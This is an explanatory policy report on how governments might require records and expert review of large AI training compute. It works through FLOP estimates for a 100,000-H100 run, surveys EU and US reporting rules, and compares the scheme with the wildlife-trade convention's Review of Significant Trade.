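# Record-keeping and expert review for large AI training compute

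## What compute records and expert review are meant to do

Compute records and expert review are a light form of oversight for the largest artificial intelligence (AI) projects. Companies that train AI models, or that sell or rent out the chips used for training, would keep records of the computing power ("compute") they handle and report the largest figures to a national authority. If a figure exceeds a set threshold, jumps suddenly or conflicts with another company's figure, a panel of independent specialists would question the company and issue a finding. Developers would not need permission to begin training, and officials would have no right to enter a data centre. Several jurisdictions have enacted parts of this arrangement; the rest exists only in policy papers.

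### Training runs, chips and clusters

Today's AI models are very long lists of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves it. Software passes examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this cycle an enormous number of times. Some laws also count the computation used in later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Using the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code, is a separate activity called inference.

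Almost all of this work is arithmetic on decimal numbers. One such operation is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP in a run measures its size. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for speed, so writing speed as FLOP/s (operations per second) helps keep the two apart.

An AI chip is a specialist processor for this arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments might use chips to oversee AI, uses the term only for high-end chips in data centres. This excludes the chips in games consoles and office computers. In a summary of the study, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence put data-centre AI chips at roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. Since AI chips differ in speed, analysts often convert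 a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. A cluster is a large group of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can share a single training run.

Chips are easy to count. They are physical objects, and the UN's scientific advisers estimate that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. A chip can do only one job at a time, so its hours of use can be added up. Cloud companies, which rent out most of the chips that developers use, already log those hours because they bill for them. Data and algorithms are harder to track because anyone who obtains a copy can easily make another, and the original owner may never know.

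A model's abilities, unlike its training compute, have no standard unit of measurement. Developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it once it exists, and tests can miss things. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says many properties of advanced models are hard to verify, even for the companies that built them, because techniques for reading a model's inner workings are still inadequate. Compute therefore serves as a stand-in for abilities. General performance tends to improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute. Sastry and colleagues judge compute a good rough proxy for risk in the most capable general-purpose models, but a poorer one for small models with one dangerous speciality.

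### A run on 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days. To calculate how much compute the run used, an official needs the speed of one chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

NVIDIA's product page lists a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS, or 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, for the server version of the H100 in the 16-bit number formats common in training. According to a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet, this speed assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some of the arithmetic when the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. When it announced the chip, NVIDIA (2022) said that sparsity doubles the speed. Ordinary "dense" training does not benefit from sparsity, so the right figure is half the listed one, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The preliminary figures in the announcement, 1,000 teraFLOPS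 dense and 2,000 sparse, agree with this to within about 1%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of the cluster | 100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Speed at 40% utilisation | 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 0.40 | 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Length of the run | 90 days × 24 hours × 3,600 seconds | 7.776 × 10^6 seconds |
| Size of the run | 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds | about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

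Utilisation is the uncertain number here, and the 40% is an assumption. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and some break down, so a cluster never runs at its peak for long. At 30% utilisation, the same chips would perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP over the same 90 days, and at 50% about 3.8 × 10^26. The true value has to come from the developer's own logs, because a specification sheet doesn't show it.

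An honest mistake over sparsity would do more damage. A clerk who copied the headline speed, which assumes sparsity, would report 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the real total. The same mistake could determine whether a cluster has to be reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. The example cluster's dense speed is 9.9 × 10^19, just below that threshold, but its sparse speed is nearly double the threshold.

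Other measures of the run are easier to agree on. Running 100,000 chips for ninety days uses 216 million chip-hours, the quantity a cloud company would list on its invoice. Electricity use provides a further check. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 12,500 of them would draw about 127 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. At a steady pace, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, on its third day, and 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in New York's new law, on its thirtieth.

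### Record, report, trigger, review

A record is information that a company must keep and produce on request. For the example run, the developer's records might cover the dates, the number and type of chips, the chip-hours, the number format, the utilisation and the rental contract. The cloud company would hold matching records from its side.

A report is the part of those records that the company sends to the authority, on a schedule or after some event. It can be very short. "One run, 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, 216 million chip-hours" might be enough for a first filing, while the company keeps the underlying logs.

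A review trigger is any rule that selects a case for closer attention. The simplest is a threshold, a stated quantity such as 10^26 FLOP above which a duty applies. Other rules can select cases with a sudden increase or a mismatch between two reports. If the developer declared 216 million chip-hours and its cloud company declared 300 million, the gap of 84 million would be a reason to ask questions without presuming wrongdoing.

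A flagged case then goes to expert review, a structured examination by independent specialists that ends in a finding or a recommendation. The specialists might learn that the developer had used the missing 84 million hours for inference and had left them out because the form covered only training, or they might learn of a second run. The scheme can be called light mainly because many companies would keep records, but fewer would report and only a handful would face a panel.

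Several stricter instruments also rely on counting compute, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

A developer needs a licence before starting the work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a system in which developers would have to register before using large amounts of compute, and companies renting out chips would check for notification before granting access. The example run could not begin until those checks were complete. A records scheme might also require advance notice, but the developer could start without waiting for an answer.

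In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes runs in a given period and let developers trade permits for it. Safer developers would need fewer permits per unit of compute. The regulator would need good records to make this work, but an authority can also collect records without limiting anyone's compute.

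Export controls govern who may buy chips, and licensing files count the chips approved for sale, not the chips buyers hold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises US licensing files released in November 2026 by the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but as of May none of them had shipped. A record of chips held under those approvals would therefore have shown none.

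Inspection is the instrument least like the scheme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites and compare the material they find with the accounts the state has submitted, and Ansari lists several proposals for a similar AI body. An inspection power here means a legal right to enter premises and examine equipment or records without fresh consent each time. Reviewers without this power depend on what the company hands over and what its suppliers and customers have recorded. CITES, the wildlife trade convention, has worked mainly from national trade records for decades, but the parallel with AI chips is only an analogy, and CITES members have not proposed a plan for chips.

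### The position in December 2026

Most of the duties now in law require large developers to disclose how they manage risk, and compute figures mainly determine which models are covered. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two start at the beginning of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that Illinois also requires independent audits. New York's law applies above 10^26 operations, including later training stages, and the National Law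 Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to put their computing assumptions in writing, which would create a compute record of sorts. The 2023 federal order required companies to give notice of very large runs and clusters until it was revoked in January 2025. Congress has not passed a replacement, though Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes one of several competing drafts. The Commerce Department separately licenses chip exports and on 16 November issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips through overseas data centres. No international scheme appears to require compute records, and in April 2026 Ansari described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

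### Reasons for the scheme, and doubts

The most immediate attraction of compute records is early warning. A large training run lasts for weeks or months in a place that uses as much power as a town. A finished model is far harder to follow, since one copy may need only a few dozen chips to run, and a thief or a careless employee can spread the weights in an afternoon. Training may therefore be the last stage at which an authority can easily see a project. In the example, a report on the day the run passed 10^26 FLOP would leave two months before training ended, and earlier notice would leave more. It is less clear what the authority could usefully do with that time, because it would know the size of the run but very little about the model.

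A second reason to keep compute records is to inform future laws. Sastry and colleagues point out that a court can punish a breach of a safety rule only if somebody learns of it, and they compare the need for data on AI with the climate scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI companies often don't publish the exact compute used for a model, so outsiders estimate it. A few years of consistent reports would give legislators firmer data for deciding whether to set a threshold and where. The same records could help investigators trace a harmful system to the company that runs it.

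The hope that openness about compute can build confidence between rivals rests on Cold War experience. In the "missile gap" controversy, mistaken American estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure for a larger American programme. Sastry and colleagues see a similar danger if countries build huge clusters without outsiders knowing their purpose. They also warn that openness could speed up a race in some cases. A government that learns its rival has twice as many chips as it thought may order more.

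Cost is the least serious concern about record-keeping. Only tens of organisations develop frontier AI, and cloud companies already collect much of the data for billing. Ansari takes the 2023 order's brief time in force as evidence that such reporting is administratively workable. Expert review is harder to arrange because it needs people who can judge a training run, and many of them work for the developers under review or may want to later.

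Secrecy is a more serious concern. An authority that gathered every large developer's figures would know who was ahead and by how much, and commercial and foreign spies would want that information. Sastry and colleagues worry even about staff who move between the regulator and competing firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security that is sharpest where a basic fact, such as a cluster's location or capacity, reveals something of strategic value. This works against the hope that records might reassure rivals, because the same figures could also help them.

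The checking is also weak. Ansari finds that the EU's rules, the former US order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all rely on developers' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them. A developer could split a run across several cloud companies and report each part as a small job. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight, but would allow a verification system to begin with it because sophisticated checks inside the chips would take years to build and spread. A power draw of 127 megawatts is hard to hide, but satellite images and power readings can reveal a data centre without revealing what its chips compute, and most data centres do other work as well. The hardest case is undeclared compute, meaning AI chips or uses of them that appear in no report. If a company leaves out a whole cluster, the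 panel has no suspicious figure to examine unless the firm that sold the chips has filed a number that does not match the company's report.

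## How the wildlife trade convention reviews trade it cannot inspect

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) is a 1973 treaty under which governments license and record trade in listed animals and plants. Its small international staff, the Secretariat, can't search a warehouse or count animals in a forest unless the country concerned agrees, so it works mainly from figures that governments compile about their own trade. An AI authority that could read company filings but not enter data centres would be in a similar position. Since 1992, CITES committees have used governments' trade figures to identify doubtful exports through a procedure called the Review of Significant Trade, which can end with other countries refusing those exports.

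### Permits and the finding behind them

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973; unofficial copy from the Centre for International Law) sets rules for three lists of species, called appendices. Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction, and governments may allow trade in them only in exceptional circumstances. Appendix II mainly covers species that could become threatened if trade went uncontrolled. A country can add a species to Appendix III to ask other members to help control its trade. The Review of Significant Trade deals with Appendix II species, for which commercial trade is legal and sometimes heavy.

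Under Article IV of CITES, an exporter of an Appendix II specimen needs a permit from the country's Management Authority, the office that handles CITES paperwork. The office must be satisfied that the exporter obtained the specimen legally and that a live animal will travel with as little risk of injury or cruelty as possible. It also needs a non-detriment finding, which is advice from a separate national body, the Scientific Authority, that the export "will not be detrimental to the survival of that species". The Scientific Authority must then monitor both the permits granted and the actual exports. It must recommend limits if trade threatens to push the species towards eligibility for Appendix I or below the numbers it needs to fill its role in its ecosystem.

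The country that earns money from the trade also decides whether the trade is safe, which is an obvious weakness. But the paperwork gives outsiders something to check. Every consignment needs its own permit, which carries a control number and expires after six months. Officials in the importing country must see the permit before they admit the goods, and they then cancel and keep it. A legal shipment therefore leaves records with two governments, and the exporting government controls only one set. Some trade does not leave both records. For example, goods in transit under customs control need no permit, and a certificate of captive breeding can replace one.

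### Records, annual reports and consent

Article VIII requires each country to keep records of its trade in listed species, covering the names and addresses of exporters and importers, the permits granted, the partner countries, the species and the quantities, with size and sex where these apply. Each year the country sends the Secretariat a summary, which can leave out the names and addresses. The public can see the summary unless the country's own law prevents it. A compute scheme could also combine full records with a less detailed report, but leaving out names would do little to hide developers' identities when only tens of organisations train frontier models.

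The Secretariat may ask a government for any further information it considers necessary. If it concludes that trade is harming a listed species, or that a country isn't carrying out the treaty effectively, it informs the country under Article XIII. The country must reply as soon as possible with the relevant facts, but only "insofar as its laws permit", and propose a remedy where appropriate. If the country considers an inquiry desirable, people it has expressly authorised may carry one out. Neither the Secretariat nor a rival government can send investigators on its own authority. The next Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member countries, reviews the results and may make recommendations. CITES (2023) described its approach to countries that fall short as "supportive and non-adversarial".

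Importing countries can restrict trade without the exporting country's consent. Article XIV preserves every member's right to adopt stricter rules than the treaty's, up to a complete ban on trade in a species. If CITES advises its members to stop accepting one country's lizards, each importing government can act under its own law. The exporting country can still refuse outsiders access to its forests, but it may lose export sales.

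### From trade figures to a suspension

The rules of the review are in Resolution Conf. 12.8, which members last amended in 2019. The 2025 conference in Samarkand seems to have left it unchanged. InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties, still lists the 2019 version but marks about 30 other resolutions as revised in 2025. The steps and deadlines described here come from a slightly older text, the revision that the treaty's scientific bodies, the Animals and Plants Committees, proposed in CITES's *Evaluation of the Review of Significant Trade* (2016). Regional representatives nominate the members of both committees. Members of the treaty may have changed some details in 2019, although CITES's *Species selected following CoP18* (2020), a Secretariat paper written under the current version, has the same opening stage.

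In a hypothetical case, a country exports 2,000 wild-caught lizards a year for four years and 9,000 in the fifth.

Members hold a conference about every three years, after which the Secretariat has 90 days to start or commission a summary of recorded direct exports over the five most recent years. For the 2020 round, it asked the UN Environment Programme's World Conservation Monitoring Centre to prepare the summary from the CITES Trade Database, which holds the statistics from annual reports. The analysts leave out captive-bred animals and count those of wild, ranched, unknown or unreported origin. They look for sharp increases and high volumes, and apply a separate volume test that depends on how threatened the species is worldwide. The lizards' five-year total of 17,000 might fall below the volume cut-off, but exports in the final year are four and a half times the earlier level, which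 could qualify as a sharp increase. The 2016 text contains no fixed cut-offs. Analysts explain their method with each set of results, so they can adjust it without an amendment.

A committee can't examine every export that meets these tests. In 2020 the Secretariat planned a shortlist of about 15 pairs, each of one species and one exporting country. It would publish the list before the Animals Committee met and notify the countries on it so that they could respond. The committee would then choose a limited number of pairs of greatest concern. A case can also enter the review between these rounds if there is evidence of an urgent problem.

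Within 30 days of the committee choosing a species, the Secretariat writes to the country to explain the choice and ask for the scientific basis of the exports. The country has 60 days to answer, and the letter must explain the consequences of not replying. A questionnaire drafted for the purpose covers the size and trend of the population, threats to it, illegal trade, and any years in which exports exceeded a quota. It also covers whether the trade figures represent permits issued or animals shipped, and how officials tell captive-bred animals from wild ones. The data requested should be proportionate to how vulnerable the species is. Replies go on the CITES website.

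The Secretariat or its consultants then write a report on the species' biology, management and trade, and provisionally assign the case to a category. The category is "action is needed" if the country appears not to be meeting Article IV, "less concern" if it appears to be, and "unknown status" if the writers can't tell. The country has another 60 days to comment. At its second meeting after the conference, the committee must move every unknown case into one of the other categories and give reasons. Suppose the country in the lizard example insists that the animals are common but has never surveyed them. The consultants might label the case unknown, but the committee would have to decide whether the missing evidence was a reason for action.

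If the committee chooses "less concern", the case closes and the Secretariat tells the country within 30 days. Otherwise the committee drafts recommendations, which the Secretariat sends within 30 days of the meeting. Each recommendation needs a deadline, normally at least 90 days away, and a measurable sign of completion. For the lizards, the committee might recommend an interim quota of 2,000 a year, followed by a population survey and a monitoring programme. The model wording for interim quotas bars exports until the Secretariat has published the quota. A country that wants to raise the quota must first justify the increase and seek agreement from the Secretariat and the committee's chair.

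Once the country reports back or the deadline passes, the Secretariat consults committee members and decides whether the country has done enough. If it has, the case closes. If new information has made a recommendation outdated, the committee can revise it. If the country has failed to act, the Secretariat refers the case to the Standing Committee, the group of governments that oversees CITES between conferences. As a last resort, the Standing Committee may recommend that all members suspend trade in the species with that country. A suspension should end only when the country shows that it complies with Article IV, and the Standing Committee re-examines any suspension older than two years.

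The stated periods add up to at least 270 days: 30 for the first letter, 60 for the reply, 60 for comments on the report, 30 to send the recommendations and at least 90 to carry them out. A real case takes longer because it also has to wait for the consultants and committee meetings. After the August 2019 conference, the Animals Committee did not plan to choose its new cases until July 2020.

### How well the review works

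The review depends on annual reports that some countries fail to send. In February 2025 the Standing Committee told the Secretariat to establish whether the Bahamas, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Malawi, Mali and Samoa had failed to report for three consecutive years without adequate justification. According to CITES (2025), the Secretariat would then advise members not to authorise trade in any listed species with the countries at fault until they submitted the missing reports. This penalty is much broader than the suspension that normally ends a review, which affects a single species. A country with heavy lizard exports therefore risks more by not reporting for three years than by reporting those exports. Even so, the review can lack a country's figures for three years before the penalty applies.

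Reports that do arrive may not be comparable. In draft decisions on stony corals, CITES asked for clearer guidance on the terms and units that countries use in their annual reports, and for expert advice on the conversion factors that analysts apply to coral in the Review of Significant Trade. *CITES CoP20 Highlights* (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 conference adopted the coral proposals with amendments. If one exporter declares pieces of coral and another declares kilograms, a bad conversion factor can make ordinary trade look suspicious or hide a real problem. Compute reports could have the same problem if some use the H100's dense speed and others its sparse speed.

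Import and export figures can also disagree when both governments are honest. Suppose the lizard country grants a permit for 1,000 animals in November, and the dealer ships 800 in February while the permit is still valid. If the exporting country counts permits, it will report 1,000 animals for the first year. If the importing country counts arrivals, it will report 800 for the second. Reviewers can't treat the gap as a sign of smuggling until they know what each country counted, so the question about permits and shipments is one of the more useful on the questionnaire. A compute panel would need to ask something similar when comparing the chip-hours a cloud company reserved with the chip-hours a developer used.

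Slowness has been a long-running complaint. An advisory group of committee members, governments and invited experts met in Germany in 2012 and called for a shorter, simpler process. The evaluation it worked on was itself slow. The committees were already re-examining the rules in CITES's *Revision of Resolution Conf. 8.9 (Rev.)* (2002), and members asked that year for terms of reference for an evaluation, but the committees did not present its conclusions until 2016. Cases under Article XIII can also be slow. CITES listed Laos and Nigeria among them in 2023, and both were still on the Standing Committee's agenda for February 2025.

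It is harder to say whether the review protects species. In the 2016 CITES evaluation, the committees called effectiveness the most difficult part of their task to assess. They had some case studies but thought a full comparison of costs and benefits would rest on individual judgement. After 24 years of reviews, they still had no routine way to measure the results. They proposed a database to track each case and a regular audit of past cases, to check whether countries had become better at making their scientific findings.

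A fall in recorded trade would be weak evidence in any case. When members suspend imports, legal exports drop almost automatically, but traders can smuggle the animals or relabel them as captive-bred. Relabelled animals would also drop out of the analysis used to select cases. CITES has a separate review for animals that countries report as bred in captivity, and members revised its rules in 2025, according to InforMEA. A country can also leave the review by setting its export quota at zero, and could then quietly raise the quota once the case had closed. In 2016 the committees discovered that they had accidentally deleted a safeguard against this, and they proposed requiring the country to report and justify any change. A compute panel would face the same problem if it closed a case because a developer had promised to postpone a training run.

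Some of the criticism concerns fairness to the countries under review. The 2012 meeting asked for stricter selection criteria, a more informative first letter, a clear end to every case and more openness about how the Secretariat decides that a country has complied. The 2016 revision met much of this by providing written reasons, two chances to comment and a notice when a case closes, and the 2020 plan added a warning before selection. The Secretariat still gathers the evidence, judges the country's progress and advises on the response, although committee members check its judgement and governments make the final decision. The procedure offers no independent appeal against a suspension. The treaty allows arbitration between members, but only if both sides agree. InforMEA lists a 2025 decision on the "scope and application" of recommendations to suspend trade, so members apparently still see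 questions to settle about them.

Reviewing one species at a time can also be inefficient when the same country keeps coming up. CITES once reviewed Madagascar's trade as a whole, and in 2016 the committees proposed studying the lessons from that review. Harris and colleagues reported that the 2025 conference adopted amended proposals on country-wide reviews. The equivalent for compute would be to examine a company's total chip holdings and use instead of opening a new case for each flagged run.

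Staff and money limit what the reviewers can do. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–8 February 2025* (2025) says that delegates to that month's Standing Committee meeting faced more than 127 working documents in six days and deferred eight substantial issues. CITES's *Summary Record* (2025) shows that the Secretariat told the same meeting that members owed $1.3 million in contributions for the years up to 2023. The 2025 conference raised the budget by 6.98%. Better reviews also cost more. The Secretariat warned in 2016 that the revised method would need more work from consultants, and estimated that the proposed database, guide, training material and country-wide study would cost about $100,000 in total, which outside donors would have to provide.

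### Applying the steps to AI compute

The comparison below is original analysis and does not come from CITES or from an AI proposal.

| Step in CITES | Possible counterpart for compute | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Export permit with a non-detriment finding | Notice of a large run, with the developer's own risk assessment | Scientists have no agreed safe amount of compute, and a light scheme would not require permission |
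| Trade records in two countries | Chip records from seller and buyer, or chip-hours from cloud company and developer | A developer using its own chips at home has no outside party recording the run |
| Annual report | Report of the largest runs and chip holdings | A run may finish long before a yearly report arrives |
| Selection by volume or sharp increase | Review trigger | Compute use is rising across the industry, so an increase may be ordinary growth |
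| Questions, category and recommendations | Expert review ending in a finding | CITES questions governments, while an AI panel would question companies |
| Suspension of trade by other members | Refusal by suppliers to sell chips or rent them out | A company can keep using the chips it already owns |

The biggest difference is that AI training has no known safe limit. Suppose the lizard population is 50,000 and would grow by 10% a year if nobody caught any. Dealers could take about 5,000 a year without shrinking it, but not 9,000. Biologists often lack one or both of these numbers, and according to the 2016 CITES text, information on the status of many species is frequently unavailable. But biologists know what kind of survey would help. No equivalent calculation exists for a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, because compute is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

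The convention's approach is hard to apply to training runs because most of them take place within one country. The treaty defines trade as export, re-export, import and the landing of specimens from international waters, so a domestic sale creates no permit and no matching foreign record. Chips are a closer match because many cross borders, leaving records with both a seller and a buyer. But unlike most wildlife exports, a chip can stay in productive use for years after its only recorded shipment, so trade figures would have to feed into a running count of the chips each company holds.

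The CITES timetable is also far too slow for a single training run. The Secretariat may take 30 days to send its first letter and the country 60 days to answer, so a developer could finish the 90-day example run on 100,000 H100s on the day its reply was due. This pace works for CITES because the same export usually continues from year to year, and a quota can still protect the animals that remain. In computing, the closest parallel to this continuing trade is a company's steady accumulation of chips. A review of a run already under way would need deadlines of days or weeks.

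A trade suspension would affect AI companies unevenly, and suppliers would have the least influence over those that had already bought the most chips. An exporter of live lizards loses foreign sales as soon as other countries stop importing them. A developer that rents its chips could lose access almost as quickly if cloud companies refused to serve it, but one that owns 100,000 chips could keep training with them until they wore out or became outdated.

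## Records of large training runs

Most legal exports under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, start with a permit, and governments can build their trade figures from those permits. A training run has no such permit, and the closest substitute is a record written by the developer. Reviewers who cannot enter the data centre therefore depend on how much that record contains and how many of its entries someone else can confirm.

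### What a useful record contains

The easiest entries to confirm are the developer's name, the site, the dates, the type of chip, and the chip-hours used. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud provider's invoices contain the same facts. Ansari rates this billing data as usable for oversight now, but each provider sees only its own customers, and a developer that owns its chips has no such invoices.

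"Compute" can mean different things in different contexts, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, so a record should list chips, chip-hours and FLOP separately. Total FLOP is the hardest of these to confirm. H100s have counters that track their arithmetic, but according to Ansari, engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. A total alone is therefore of little use, and the record should also include the figures and method used to calculate it.

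Lineage means the older models that contributed to the new one. A developer may start from an older model's weights or train on text generated by an older model, and a run that uses little compute can then produce a very capable model. Later training stages also need their own entries, since they may begin weeks after the main run ends. A named officer should sign and date each version of the record, so that investigators have someone to question if the figures turn out to be knowingly false.

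The entries below, for the 100,000-chip run, are invented except for the figures worked out earlier.

| Entry | Sample record |
|---|---|
| Developer | Developer A |
| Site and owner of the chips | One data centre in Ohio, rented from cloud company B |
| Dates | 1 May to 29 July 2026 (90 days) |
| Chips and chip-hours | 100,000 H100s; 216 million chip-hours, matching B's invoices |
| Number format and peak speed | 16-bit, dense; 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip |
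| Utilisation | 40%, averaged from the chips' own counters |
| FLOP estimated from chips | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Model and data | 900 billion active weights; 50 trillion tokens |
| FLOP estimated from model and data | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Reason for the difference | Recalculation to save memory; work repeated after faults |
| Lineage | New weights; 4% of the text came from A's previous model |
| Later stages | Reinforcement learning from 10 August: 20,000 H100s for 30 days at 25% utilisation, about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
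| Signature | Head of training and chief financial officer, 15 September 2026, version 2 |

### Two ways to estimate FLOP

The sample record contains two totals because developers can estimate FLOP from the hardware or from the model. The hardware estimate is the one worked through earlier:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

The other estimate ignores the chips. It needs the number of weights (which developers usually call parameters) and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes:

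FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The six is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per weight per token. When the model makes a prediction, it multiplies the weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about twice as many, or four more. For the sample run, 6 × 9 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 gives 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is about 12% below the hardware estimate, though a developer can report both figures honestly. Software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later, but the formula counts that arithmetic only once. When a cluster crashes and training resumes from the last saved copy, the chips also repeat some work on tokens that the developer counts only once. The formula also omits some of the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the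 text.

Larger gaps are usually due to a mistake. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights belong in the formula. If Developer A's model had 4.5 trillion weights in total and a clerk entered that figure instead of the 900 billion used for each token, the estimate would be five times too high. A clerk who counted a multiplication and its paired addition as one operation instead of two would halve the estimate.

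A match between the two totals can also be misleading. Engineers sometimes define utilisation as the arithmetic in the weights-and-tokens formula divided by the chips' peak capacity. For the sample run that gives 35%, and putting 35% into the hardware equation gives exactly 2.7 × 10^26 because the 35% was calculated from that total. A record should therefore state which definition the company used and whether it measured utilisation or derived it from the weights-and-tokens total.

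### The American attempt

In Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models with possible military or security uses. The section also required anyone who acquired a very large cluster to report its location and total computing power. Commerce issued a mandatory survey in January 2024, then proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

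Under the September 2024 proposal, a company would notify Commerce by email every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Commerce planned to cover models trained mainly on biological sequences in a separate survey with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

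A cluster would count if its network ran at more than 300 gigabits per second and its theoretical peak for AI training exceeded 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity". That wording would have settled the earlier question about the 100,000 H100s, whose dense 16-bit speed is 9.9 × 10^19, about 1,000 chips short of the threshold. But the proposal did not specify a number format, and H100s work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for part of their training. At 8-bit speed, the same cluster would reach about 2 × 10^20, and its owner would have to report it.

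A company's first email could be short, and Commerce would reply with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer, with extensions possible. The questions had to cover training activities, who owned and held the model weights, how the company protected both, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. After its last reportable activity, a company would confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

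Requiring developers to report their plans for the next six months would have solved much of the timing problem in the CITES procedure. A notice due on 15 January covered plans up to 15 July. If Developer A had already decided by January to start its run on 1 May, Commerce could have had written answers well before training began. But a developer that decided in late April would not have had to file until 15 July, two weeks before the run ended.

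The proposal was weaker on record-keeping, because it did not list the logs companies had to keep. The compulsory topics did not include a run's exact FLOP total or how the company estimated it, although Commerce could have asked for both. A company could have complied by reporting a run "above 10^26" and describing its security. Commerce had framed the exercise mainly as a survey of the defence industry, so it wanted to know which companies had useful models and whether the armed forces could rely on them.

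The Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It estimated that the paperwork would take all of them together 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. It promised to treat their answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act. The Act also allows the president to inspect books, records and premises, a much stronger power than asking the written questions in the proposal.

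Comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. A later president could revive the idea under the Defense Production Act as long as Congress keeps the necessary powers in force. The 2024 survey tested a questionnaire that could be reused, but there is no record of how companies would have coped with quarterly filing.

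### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act uses both a notification and a file that the company keeps. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the 10^25 FLOP condition, or after the developer learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer can argue at the same time that its model does not pose the serious risks the law presumes.

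The second trigger matters more for a planned run. Developer A's model would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day of training, which would put the deadline at about day 17. But a developer that rents 100,000 chips for 90 days knows in advance roughly how much compute they will deliver. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before a large run starts and to notify the Commission then if they expect to cross the threshold.

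The technical documentation listed in Annex XI includes the model's design, number of parameters, the origin and preparation of its data, the computing resources used in training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of models above the threshold must add their evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing. They must keep the file up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to keep old versions of the file for ten years after a model's release.

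Developer A would therefore send a short notification and keep most of the sample record in its own files. Annex XI does not specifically require chip types, chip-hours, site addresses or rental contracts, so a company could give a FLOP total and a training time without the entries that a cloud company could confirm.

The 2025 guidelines, which are not binding, describe both the hardware method and the model-and-data method for counting training compute. They let the developer choose any approach that it believes to be accurate within 30% of the figure it reports. The two totals in the sample record are well within that margin, but copying the sparse chip speed would exceed it by doubling the result. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the new version if its changes used more than a third of the original model's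 training compute.

The Act counts compute cumulatively. According to its recitals, the explanatory text before the legal articles, the total includes pre-training (the long first stage on a large body of data), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data by other models. The count therefore covers more than the final run, but it applies to one model and excludes the company's other experiments.

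### Logging every workload

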